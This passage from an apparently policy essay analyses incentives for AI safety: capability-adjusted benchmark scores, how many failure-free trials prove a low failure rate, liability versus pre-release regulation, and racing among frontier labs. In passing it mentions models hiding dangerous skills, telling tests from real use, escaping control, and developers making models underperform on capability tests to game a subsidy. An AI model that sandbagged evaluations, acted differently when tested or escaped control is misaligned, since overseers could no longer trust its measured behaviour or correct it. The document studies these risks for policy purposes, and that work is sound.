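At a payment of $3.5 million per point, the detector makes a profit of $8 million, compared with $6 million for pretraining and $5 million for human-feedback training. A flat subsidy could never make the detector the most profitable of the three.

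However, the payments depend heavily on the slope of the line. Human-feedback training would get nothing if another set of models gave a slope of 1, and $10.5 million if it gave a slope of a quarter. Wang and colleagues saw large swings as they added models, which suggests that this is a realistic problem.

They also tried this kind of adjustment themselves, removing the part of each safety score that two tests of general knowledge could explain and comparing the rest with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. For R-Judge, on the same 18 models, the correlation was 0.41, 0.19 or −0.46, depending on which of three standard formulas they used to score the answers. AgentHarm's adjusted score had a stronger correlation, 0.72, with a different test, which measured resistance to jailbreaks. But AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along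 with harmful requests, so the result mainly shows that the two tests agree.

Developers could game the subtraction by making their models answer some capability test questions wrongly, which is much easier than making the models safer. With a slope of one half and a payment of $3.5 million a point, a developer would earn $1.75 million for each point of capability it hid.

The adjusted score is also the wrong measure for some purposes. If extra pretraining makes a model less likely to give false medical advice, patients benefit even though capability explains the whole gain. A funder may reasonably refuse to pay for that gain, because customers already pay for more capable models. But a regulator deciding whether the model is safe enough to release should count it.

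Ren and colleagues prefer tests designed to exclude capability, such as root-mean-square calibration error, because they doubt that researchers will keep correcting for capability once a test becomes popular. Early work on whether image-recognition models could handle damaged images used scores that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

### Three million trials without a failure

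Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a rate above p with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent, which requires:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Under this rule, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the same rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 100 operations without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 3 per cent. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the formula to systems that detect objects by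 laser, and stresses that running this many trials is necessary but not sufficient.

Public safety tests are far smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A perfect score on all 2,100 shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate of harmful answers is below about one in 700. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59 per cent chance of a perfect score on the 520 prompts in AdvBench.

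Some developers report a failure rate of 0 per cent without giving the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that rounding could hide some failures in such a figure. Even if there were none in 20 trials, the true rate could be as high as 14 per cent, compared with about 0.015 per cent after 20,000 trials without a failure.

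At a rate of one failure in a million, a model that handled 100 million conversations a day would still fail 100 times a day, so the standard is not absurdly strict. Three million trials might be affordable for a chatbot, since they would cost $300,000 at 10 cents each. For an agent that spent a day and $100 on each task, they would cost $300 million.

Choosing the right trials is harder. They should be random draws from the conditions of real use, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) observes that existing test cases often are not. Ten thousand rewordings of one question reveal much less than ten thousand different questions. Criminals choose their questions deliberately and keep trying until something works, so a model that is safe for a million ordinary users might fail against the first determined attacker. The developer also has to restart the count of trials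 when it changes the model, and models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use.

The result also depends on what counts as a pass. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent, and the best reached 92 per cent. All five would therefore meet a 95 per cent requirement on the first measure and miss it on the second.

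Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these figures do not estimate failures in ordinary use. The exam does not test safety, but consistency probably matters even more for safety. An agent that makes a safe choice 97 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of making 100 independent choices safely.

A failure rate also leaves out how bad the failures are and how often people would run into them. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 per cent relied mainly on pass or fail rates and only 36 distinguished between levels of severity. To estimate how often failures would occur, they suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. Claude 3 Haiku refused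 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those for hateful content. But people ask for hateful content more often, so the estimated failures were about 7 in 100,000 queries for hateful content, compared with 1 in 100,000 for self-harm.

### From proofs to good conduct

Some properties of AI systems are much easier to verify than others. The table gives a rough ranking, starting with the easiest.

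| Property | Best available evidence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A program meets a mathematical specification | A proof that a computer checks | The specification omits something important |
| The system around the model is secure | Inspection, and attacks by hired experts | An attacker tries something new |
| The model lacks a dangerous skill | Experts' attempts to draw the skill out | The model hides the skill, or further training restores it |
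| The model refuses known kinds of harmful request | Large samples of prompts | Someone finds a new way to ask |
| The model very rarely fails in ordinary use | Millions of trials drawn from real use | The model changes, or people start using it differently |
| The model behaves well in new situations | Its past conduct, and partial knowledge of how it works | The new situation differs from the old ones in a way that matters |

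Machine-checked proofs come closest to meeting all four conditions. Anyone can run the checker, and it is very hard to get a false proof past a good checker, no matter who wrote the proof. But nobody knows how to write "this model is honest" as a mathematical specification. Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that is supposed to cut off the model's internet access.

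Security properties are also attractive because a funder that pays for better protection of a model's weights is unlikely to be paying for capability by accident. Ren and colleagues note that performance and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computing than safety and capability are in AI. Making a computer faster does not usually make it more secure.

Good conduct in new situations is the hardest to measure because evaluators cannot randomly sample situations that nobody has thought of. Yu and colleagues found that 81 per cent of the benchmarks tested only for risks that researchers had already identified, and just two benchmarks looked for unforeseen ones. Many of the worst possible accidents would happen in new situations, such as when a capable model that has behaved well gets a chance to escape control. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that if funders pay only for proofs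 and security, some researchers will switch to that work from harder problems.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that employers can use restrictions when they can't measure performance. An employer can let a salesperson on commission run some personal errands during working hours, but should be stricter with an office worker on a fixed wage whose output is hard to measure. Similarly, if evaluators can't tell how a model would behave with access to the internet or a company's bank account, a regulator could require the developer to withhold that access, and inspectors can check whether the developer has done so. The restricted model does less useful work, and developers will lose more from such restrictions as their models get better at working alone.

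## Whether to charge for risk or to decide on release

A government that can measure a model's danger, even roughly, can charge the developer for the risk, through a tax before any harm occurs or damages afterward, and let the developer decide whether to release the model. Or it can make the release decision itself. Economists who have modelled this choice for AI reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they make different assumptions about who knows what.

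### What the regulator knows and what the company can pay

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares the two approaches for accidents in general. Liability works better when the people running a risky activity know more about it than a regulator does. Regulation works better when the people running the activity could not pay for the harm, or when victims are unlikely to sue. The cost of running each system also matters.

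In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company facing liability chooses how much to spend on care, x, so as to minimise:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that the victims sue, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. A company that will certainly face a lawsuit and can pay in full takes the right amount of care. If q or y is too low, the company takes less care. A regulator can order companies to take care, but it can't tell which are more dangerous, so it sets one standard based on the average harm.

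Suppose spending $x million on care reduces the chance of an accident to 1 ÷ (1 + x), and an accident would cost $4 million at one company and $196 million at another. Ideally the first would spend $1 million and the second $13 million, and the total cost of care and expected harm would be $30 million. The best single standard requires $9 million from each, which is too much for the first company and too little for the second, and the total rises to $38 million. If victims sue only a quarter of the time, the total under liability alone is also $38 million, because the first company spends nothing and the second spends $6 million. Combining liability with a required minimum of $1 million lowers the total slightly, to $37 million.

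Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. The exceptions are when liability is so weak that nobody does more than the standard requires, or so strong that no standard is needed. Companies that underestimate a risk take even less care under liability, which is important for AI.

### Two technologies with unknown harms

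Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, assumes that everyone agrees about the risks. In the model, two versions of a technology, such as two ways of building AI, compete for a fixed number of scientists over two periods. Each successful round of research raises a version's quality by the same amount. Either version might harm outsiders, and people find out whether it does only when businesses use it.

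Suppose each improvement is worth $10 billion and a harmful version does $14 billion of damage. After one improvement, society should abandon a harmful version. After two, the harmful version is worth $20 billion, so society gains a net $6 billion by using it. Gans mostly studies harms in this range, where a technology can become good enough to justify the damage it does.

Gans compares four policies for a case where the leading version of a technology turns out to be harmful and nobody yet knows whether the other version is. Banning research on the leading version is the worst of the four, because businesses go on using the version they already have. Banning its use stops that, but leaves nobody with a reason to improve it until it is worth having. A tax equal to the damage leaves room for that improvement, but too many scientists and businesses switch to the other version, which escapes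 the tax because no one has shown it to be harmful. Liability corrects this excess switching, because they also expect to pay if the other version does damage. It does at least as well as the tax even if nobody can pay more than the technology has earned.

The abstract first claimed that liability and similar instruments beat advance restrictions in "most scenarios", but Gans later changed "most" to "many". If the damage exceeded $20 billion, even the improved version would not be worth using, and the case for a ban would be much stronger.

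Gans also concludes, less obviously, that if a government fears the leading version may be harmful, improving that version can be better insurance against the harm than improving its rival. Suppose, to simplify the example, that the leader has had one improvement and the rival none, and that there is time for one more. Each has a 50 per cent chance of being harmful, and society will find out whether either is harmful before choosing between them. If the leader proves harmful, a second improvement to it would still leave society with $6 billion. Improving the rival instead would be worth $10 billion if the rival is safe and nothing if it isn't, or $5 billion on average.

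With damage of $16 billion, the improved leader would be worth only $4 billion, and the rival would be the better insurance. The size of the damage also matters in the full model. With the same 50 per cent chance, if the damage is more than one and a half times the value of an improvement, the government should not want more scientists on the leader than the market would put there. If it is less, the government may want more, although the market already tends to crowd scientists onto the leading version.

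An AI company could quote this result to defend almost any capability research, but the result depends on the damage staying the same as quality rises. The second improvement makes the technology's benefits outweigh the damage without reducing the damage. If a model twice as capable did twice the damage, improving a harmful model would never make it worth using.

### An optimistic developer

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) drop the assumption that everyone agrees. They study one developer who has a finished algorithm and is more optimistic about its effects than the rest of society.

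Suppose a release would earn $5 million and might cause $100 million of harm. The developer puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent and society puts it at 10 per cent. If the developer is liable for all the harm, it expects to pay $1 million, so it releases the model. Society expects to lose $10 million, twice what the release earns, so by society's estimate the developer makes the wrong decision even under full liability.

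Damages of ten times the harm would raise the expected payment to $10 million, but the court would have to know the developer's private estimate of the risk, and the developer would need $1 billion to pay them. No multiple would deter a developer that was certain its model was safe. Weil's punitive damages have the same weakness, because a developer that doubts the risk also doubts that it will have to pay them.

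A charge of $10 million before release doesn't depend on what the developer believes. It would keep the model off the market, which is right if nobody can learn more about the model. But the developer could first try the model on some of its users, and in that case charging in advance can lead to too much experimentation.

Suppose a trial's chance of revealing whether the model is harmful equals the square root of the share of users in it, so a trial on a quarter of users has a 50 per cent chance. The developer pays $10 million times the share of users in the trial, and can release the model to everyone in a second period if the trial shows it to be safe. Society would want about 20 per cent of users in the trial, while the developer would choose about 25 per cent, because it is more confident of a good result and so expects more from the trial. This gap is small, but if society thought harm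 as likely as not and charged accordingly, the developer's trial would be about four times the size society wanted.

The government could correct this by charging optimistic developers more for trials, but they would then pretend to be pessimists. A single rate based on the average developer would be wrong for most developers.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first approves the model or limits it to a trial of a set size. After a trial, it uses the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, since an optimistic developer will run the largest trial allowed. The rule also works for a judgment-proof developer, because it doesn't rely on the threat of damages, which might not deter such a developer even if it accepted society's estimate of the risk.

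Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a tax with sudden jumps, which confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right trial size, would have the same effect. Their result therefore does not entirely favour rules over charges. Their conclusion has also changed. In a 2023 version, they found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap. In the May 2026 version, they keep the two-stage rule.

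### If the developer is right

The two-stage rule is best by society's estimate of the risk, but the developer may know its model better than anyone else. The table continues the same example over two periods. Under liability, the developer releases the model to everyone at once and withdraws it for the second period if it does harm. Under the two-stage rule, the regulator allows a trial on 20 per cent of users and keeps the model off the market unless the trial shows that it is safe.

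| True chance of harm | Liability: earnings minus expected harm | Two-stage rule: earnings minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, as society thinks | −$0.5m | +$1.0m |
| 1 per cent, as the developer thinks | +$9.0m | +$3.0m |

The rule gains $1.5 million if society's estimate is correct and loses about $6 million if the developer's is. Slightly more than half of that loss comes from keeping the model from most users during the trial, and the rest from the chance that a small trial reveals nothing. A government should therefore prefer the rule only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that society's estimate is correct. That condition is demanding, which is an argument for Gans's side even when beliefs differ.

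This depends on being able to stop the harm. If the damage continued through the second period even after the developer had withdrawn the model, the rule would be the better choice for a government that was only 35 per cent sure. The disagreement between the two models is partly about beliefs, but their shared assumption that society can undo a release may matter more.

### Harms that society cannot reverse

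*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which a new technology grows faster than the old one but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back to the old one. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so a more capable AI does more harm.

Society learns how likely a disaster is by waiting to see whether one happens. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and add others as confidence grows. When half the industries can't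 switch back and the damage is one to five times an industry's output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

If the new technology grows at 3.8 per cent a year instead of 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth calls for slower adoption here because it makes a disaster more damaging and reduces the loss from delay, since most of the benefits lie further in the future. When the possible damage is smaller than the benefit, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

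According to Acemoglu and Lensman, a tax set separately for each industry would produce the best path of adoption. A single rate would slow adoption but could not change which industries went first, and the most profitable uses may be among the most harmful. Their example is disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but good for the platforms. A government that can't set separate taxes could still keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until a certain date.

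In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, whereas in Gans's main model people learn only from use. If Gans is right, society could know little more after decades of caution than it did at the start. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that people might learn more from early use, and that a few industries might then experiment first.

### Which assumptions fit which harms

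AI can do many kinds of harm, and a government doesn't have to treat them all the same way.

| Harm | Could victims sue, and developers pay? | Could the developer stop it later? | Could a trial reveal it? | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly mistakes by a business agent | Usually | Yes | Yes, and so would ordinary use | Liability |
| Disinformation | Rarely, because it is spread over millions of people | Partly | Only slowly | Taxes or limits on particular uses |
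| Cyberattacks using a model with published weights | Seldom | No | Partly, through expert attacks on the model | A decision before release |
| Help with biological weapons | Not for the worst cases | No | Partly, through tests by experts | A decision before release |
| Loss of control over a model | Not for the worst cases | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | A decision before the trial as well |

Mistakes by a business agent come closest to Gans's assumptions. They are common enough that developers and their critics roughly agree on their frequency, and a developer can withdraw or repair the agent. The two sides disagree far more about how likely loss of control is. A developer that considers it practically impossible will hardly respond to the threat of damages, however large.

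Trials on users are less suitable for the dangers in the last two rows of the table. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the harm from a trial grows in proportion to the number of users, so a trial on 1 per cent of them does 1 per cent of the harm. That is reasonable for misleading answers, but one user is enough to make a weapon, and a model that escapes control during a trial may not stay confined to it. Guerreiro and colleagues also count attacks on the model by hired experts as trials. These are much better for testing the last two dangers, because the public never has access to the model.

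### Research that also raises capability

None of these models includes research that makes AI safer. In Gans's model, scientists can raise a technology's quality but not reduce the damage it does. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer has already finished its algorithm, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's, quality grows at a fixed rate. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) come a little closer in *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, where a firm can investigate possible harms early, though they find that in some cases the regulator should do all the investigating. But their firm investigates with resources it would otherwise have spent on innovation, while entangled research advances both safety and capability.

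The example of the optimistic developer partly illustrates what such research would change. Suppose the developer can pay $2 million for one of two projects, either of which would cut the chance of harm by four fifths, to 0.2 per cent by its own estimate and 2 per cent by society's. The first project does only this, while the second also makes the model more capable, which raises its earnings from $5 million to $8 million and the possible harm from $100 million to $200 million.

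Under liability, the developer expects to make $4 million without any research. The first project, which only improves safety, would reduce this to $2.8 million, because it costs $2 million and saves only $0.8 million in expected damages. The second, entangled project would raise it to $5.6 million. The developer therefore funds only the second, although by society's estimate the first would prevent $8 million of expected harm.

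A regulator that approved only models whose earnings exceeded society's estimate of the harm would block the original model and allow either improved one. The first project would then earn the developer $3 million and the second $6 million, so both would be worth funding. Deciding on release therefore makes up for the developer's optimism, but it doesn't change which project the developer prefers.

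This may not be a problem for society, which by its own estimate gains $2 million from the second project and $1 million from the first. But suppose a rival copies the capability gain and leaves out the safety work. Its model would earn $8 million, with a 10 per cent chance of causing $200 million of harm. Under liability, an equally optimistic rival would expect to pay $2 million in damages and would release the model, leaving society with an expected net loss of $12 million. The regulator would block the release if the rival needed its permission.

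## Whether incentives hold when developers race

Rivals can change how a developer responds to an incentive. Suppose three developers are worth $100 billion each. If one of them delays its next model by a month, the chance of a disaster that would ruin all three falls by half a percentage point, which is worth $500 million to that developer. The delay costs it $200 million in late sales, so it would wait if it were sure of keeping its customers. But if it would also lose customers worth $800 million to its rivals, waiting would leave it $500 million worse off, and the government would have to offer more than that to persuade it to wait.

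Together, the three developers would gain from the delay, which saves them $1.5 billion in expected losses and costs them only $200 million, because the rivals gain the customers that the first developer loses. Each developer goes too fast because it gains from arriving first and bears only part of the risk its speed adds.

### Three labs and one prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much these two forces could speed up development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a share of its compute for capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout the period. It uses another 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of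 all three.

Each lab tries to maximise:

e^(−H) × e^(−r × T) × (B + Π × p)

H is the cumulative danger from all the labs, and e^(−H) is the chance of no catastrophe. T is the number of months the lab takes to finish, and r is a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. Π is a commercial prize that only one lab wins, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth whether or not it wins. A month's head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8 per cent, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5.

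A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to danger at each level. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce H before a lab will accept it:

- under a common rule that binds every lab: r
- for a racing lab: N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, κ (0.075) measures how much a month's head start matters, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces H by at least 0.0025. For a racing lab, the reduction must be at least 0.0825, which is 33 times as much. Even without the prize, the lab would require 0.0075, because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The other 0.075 comes from the risk of losing the prize.

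| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the labs' joint value. It leaves out the public's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner, so 69 months is not necessarily the best length for society.

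### Which numbers are assumptions

The first row of the table is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would use half their compute for capability research. The model therefore shows what a common rule might do to a race that was already this fast and this dangerous, but it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

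The benefit of delay is partly an assumption too. The AI Futures Project judged that requiring safety cases and capping each company's risk would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause and used it to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Most of the table therefore depends on the assumption that an extra year would make AI much safer.

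Gan also tried a 25 per cent risk at full speed, one group of forecasters' estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. A common rule would then reduce the risk to 3.8 per cent. Racing labs still go too fast, but for a month's delay they demand a reduction in danger 6.9 times as large as a common rule requires, instead of 33 times.

The lower risk also changes which force matters more. At 75 per cent risk, removing the prize's link to speed closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39 per cent if the labs already count all the danger their own research adds, for an average of 65 per cent. At 25 per cent risk, the average falls to 44 per cent. A government that puts the risk at 75 per cent should therefore worry most about the rewards for being first, while one that puts it at 25 per cent should worry somewhat more about who bears the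 danger.

If the risk is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes the labs spend exactly half their compute on capability research. Impatience and the shared danger would be enough to push them above half. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, though the survey questions don't cover a full-speed takeoff.

### What each instrument could do to the race

Gan doesn't model prizes, taxes or liability directly, but several of the calculations suggest the most these instruments could achieve if the risk starts at 75 per cent.

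| Instrument | Effect on the labs | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies or prizes that raise every lab's safety research to 25% of its compute | They learn faster but also race harder | 53.6% |
| A release gate that halves the advantage of a head start | They cut capability research to 8% of compute | 49% |
| Liability for the losses of the other two labs | They cut capability research to 3.1% | 33% |
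| A charge on each month saved, set to match the common rule | They cut capability research to 0.06% | 6% |

The result for safety research is the most discouraging for a funder. Labs that spent five times as much on safety, raising its share to 25 per cent, would find speed less dangerous, so they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute, taking all the extra compute from customers. If the labs coordinated their pace, the same safety share would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 per cent. Better safety methods would also lead labs to speed up. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old speed, but only to 66 per cent after the labs sped up.

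Subsidies and prizes for safety are still useful in this model, since a fall of 21 percentage points is large. But they do not reduce the reward for arriving first. A government prize for the first lab to reach a safety milestone could even increase that reward, if a more capable model reaches the milestone sooner.

The effect of a release gate depends on how it treats the leading developer. Doubling the advantage from a head start would raise the risk to 81 per cent, so a regulator that approved the first applicant and kept the others waiting for months could do harm. A gate on sales would also miss some of the danger, because in Gan's model danger arises as soon as a lab trains a stronger system.

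Liability's good result in the table depends on the assumption that each lab expects to pay. In this model, a catastrophe leaves no lab with any money, so labs would have to pay earlier, for example through Weil's punitive damages for smaller accidents.

By the same equations, a charge would match the common rule only if it took about 2.7 per cent of a lab's expected value for each month the lab saved. For a lab worth $900 billion, that is about $24 billion a month. Officials would also have to know when the lab would otherwise have finished. A compute tax would be easier to collect, but it would not fall on speed alone.

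An incentive that reaches only one lab reduces the risk much less. If one lab cut its capability research to the coordinated level, the others would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three. This is still a good result for one company's restraint, but few companies would accept almost certain defeat in the race to achieve it.

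### Publishing every finding

The race also disappears in the model if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. No lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each lab's research speeds up all three labs equally and adds to the danger they share. Each lab therefore weighs all of that danger against the benefit of finishing sooner, as it would under a common rule, and together the labs choose the same slow pace.

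Gan lists three reasons why real releases fall short of this. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes. Research that a lab never publishes gives it a private reason to speed up again. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. A company that releases a finished AI model's weights but keeps its newest training methods secret therefore does little to end the race.

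Full sharing is nearly the opposite of a grant condition that holds back capability findings, and the two policies suit different situations. Full sharing slows labs when all of them are at the frontier and all publish. Holding back a single university finding may keep it from a lab that would publish nothing in return. Both policies need enforcement, because each lab gains by keeping its best finding while the others share theirs.

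### The White House accord

The American government's main attempt at a common commitment leaves speed alone. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

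- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies write that they are "committed to doing this", but the text sets no penalties and doesn't require them to publish the audits. They accept that lawmakers might eventually make the steps compulsory. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

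Gan expects no slowdown because each lab can still choose its research share under the accord, and so gains as much as before from speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory would not change this. The audits could still reduce risk by making labs take safety more seriously, but in the model, even five times as much safety research leaves the risk at 53.6 per cent.

A voluntary pledge on speed would fail in Gan's model too, because every lab would gain by breaking it. It might also raise competition-law problems, since the companies would be agreeing to hold back their products. The growth limits in the draft SAFE AI Act come closer to a common rule, because a regulator would impose them and could apply them to every large developer.

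### When labs can watch each other

The labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and never react to one another. Real companies react constantly, which could make a pledge more durable. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance at top speed. There is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits only if the leading firm goes above the threshold.

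When the risk above the threshold is constant, two cutoffs determine what the firms do:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. Suppose α is 20 per cent a year, β is 10 per cent and g is one half. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 per cent a year:

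- If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 per cent, the firms race. Racing makes their profits grow 5 percentage points faster than keeping pace with safety, which more than makes up for the risk.
- Between 5 and 10 per cent, they may either race or keep pace with safety. Both would prefer the slower path, but neither wants to slow down alone.
- Above 10 per cent, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that never will, so constant racing can't last.

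In the middle range, a promise to go slowly can hold because each firm knows the other will start racing if it breaks the promise. This is the main disagreement with Gan. The result gives some hope for voluntary pacing, but the firms consider only their own profits, so they would race at a risk of 4 per cent a year even if the public stood to lose far more than they did. A leader far above the threshold may also keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up.

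Secrecy makes a promise to pace harder to keep. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay, when the models go on sale. In the same example, with a discount rate of 20 per cent and a yearly risk of 6 per cent, pacing can last only if the delay is at most about 17 months. At a risk of 5.5 per cent, the limit is about 8 months. This is a good argument for disclosure rules that cover internal models. The accord's audits might also help if the companies shared the auditors' findings about their capabilities with one another.

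Safety subsidies look better here than in Gan's model. If faster safety research raised g from one half to three quarters, the cutoffs would fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, so constant racing would no longer be stable at a risk of 6 per cent.

Entangled research could undo this. Suppose the same findings also raised the firms' top speed by half. The gap between top speed and safety progress would then be 50 per cent larger than at the start, and the cutoffs would rise to 7.5 and 15 per cent. At a risk of 6 per cent, the firms could have kept pace with safety before the findings, but now they would only race. A funder therefore needs to ask whether a project's absolute gain in safety speed exceeds its absolute gain in capability speed, since equal percentage gains can make matters worse.

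The number of developers also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, also has developers decide only once. According to Gan, it finds that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. Gan instead assumes that each additional lab brings its own compute, and the chance of catastrophe then rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. If each new lab also adds danger of its own, each lab may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan tried, up to five labs.

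Policy instruments can change how many developers are racing. A compute tax, a costly safety case or compulsory insurance might slow the race by driving out a weak developer. Cheap compute or a large prize might bring another developer to the frontier and speed up the race.

### Competition among firms that buy AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can also increase safety investment by companies that use AI models in their own products. In the paper's economic model, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model reduces the agencies' costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. The provider decides how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency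 can then do further safety training before they all compete for customers.

Accident costs fall as safety training data increases, following the sort of regular pattern that researchers have found for capability:

cost per sale = a + b ÷ n^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b measures how costly accidents are, and n is the effective amount of safety data. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in Fudenberg and Koh's model, measures how quickly accident costs fall as data increases. If β is one half, an agency needs four times as much data to halve its accident costs.

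Suppose two agencies sell similar holidays, and their costs are 40 per cent of the highest price anyone would pay. Safety training would reduce those costs to 30 per cent. Tsoy's equations can be used to calculate the effect on profits, assuming the products are 80 per cent substitutable and ignoring access fees. Before paying for the training, an agency that did it alone would raise its profit by 63 per cent, while its rival's would fall by 21 per cent. If both did it, each would gain 36 per cent before paying for it. Even if the training cost half an agency's original profit, each agency would do better to pay for it whatever the other did. Both would end up poorer, but their customers would get safer and cheaper service.

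Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the buying firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because part of each firm's gain comes from taking rivals' customers. In Gan's model, labs spend too much on speed for the same reason. Competition pushes firms towards whatever wins customers, so it helps safety when customers or courts punish accidents quickly.

The provider has a weaker incentive because its safety training benefits every agency, but it receives only part of that benefit through its fees. It may therefore invest too little. This suggests that subsidies or prizes for everyday safety should support work on the shared model rather than go to the firms that use it. Holding those firms liable for ordinary accidents can still give the provider some reason to act, because they will pay more for a safer model. Tsoy also considers making the provider liable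 and finds similar results.

In this model, minimum safety standards for the provider or the buying firms raise investment. Tsoy models competition and the costs of safety differently from Laufer and colleagues and, unlike them, does not find that a weak standard can backfire. But strict standards reduce profits, so they might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A token tax would also reduce the firms' use of AI, and therefore the number of accidents, but it would not by itself make each use safer.

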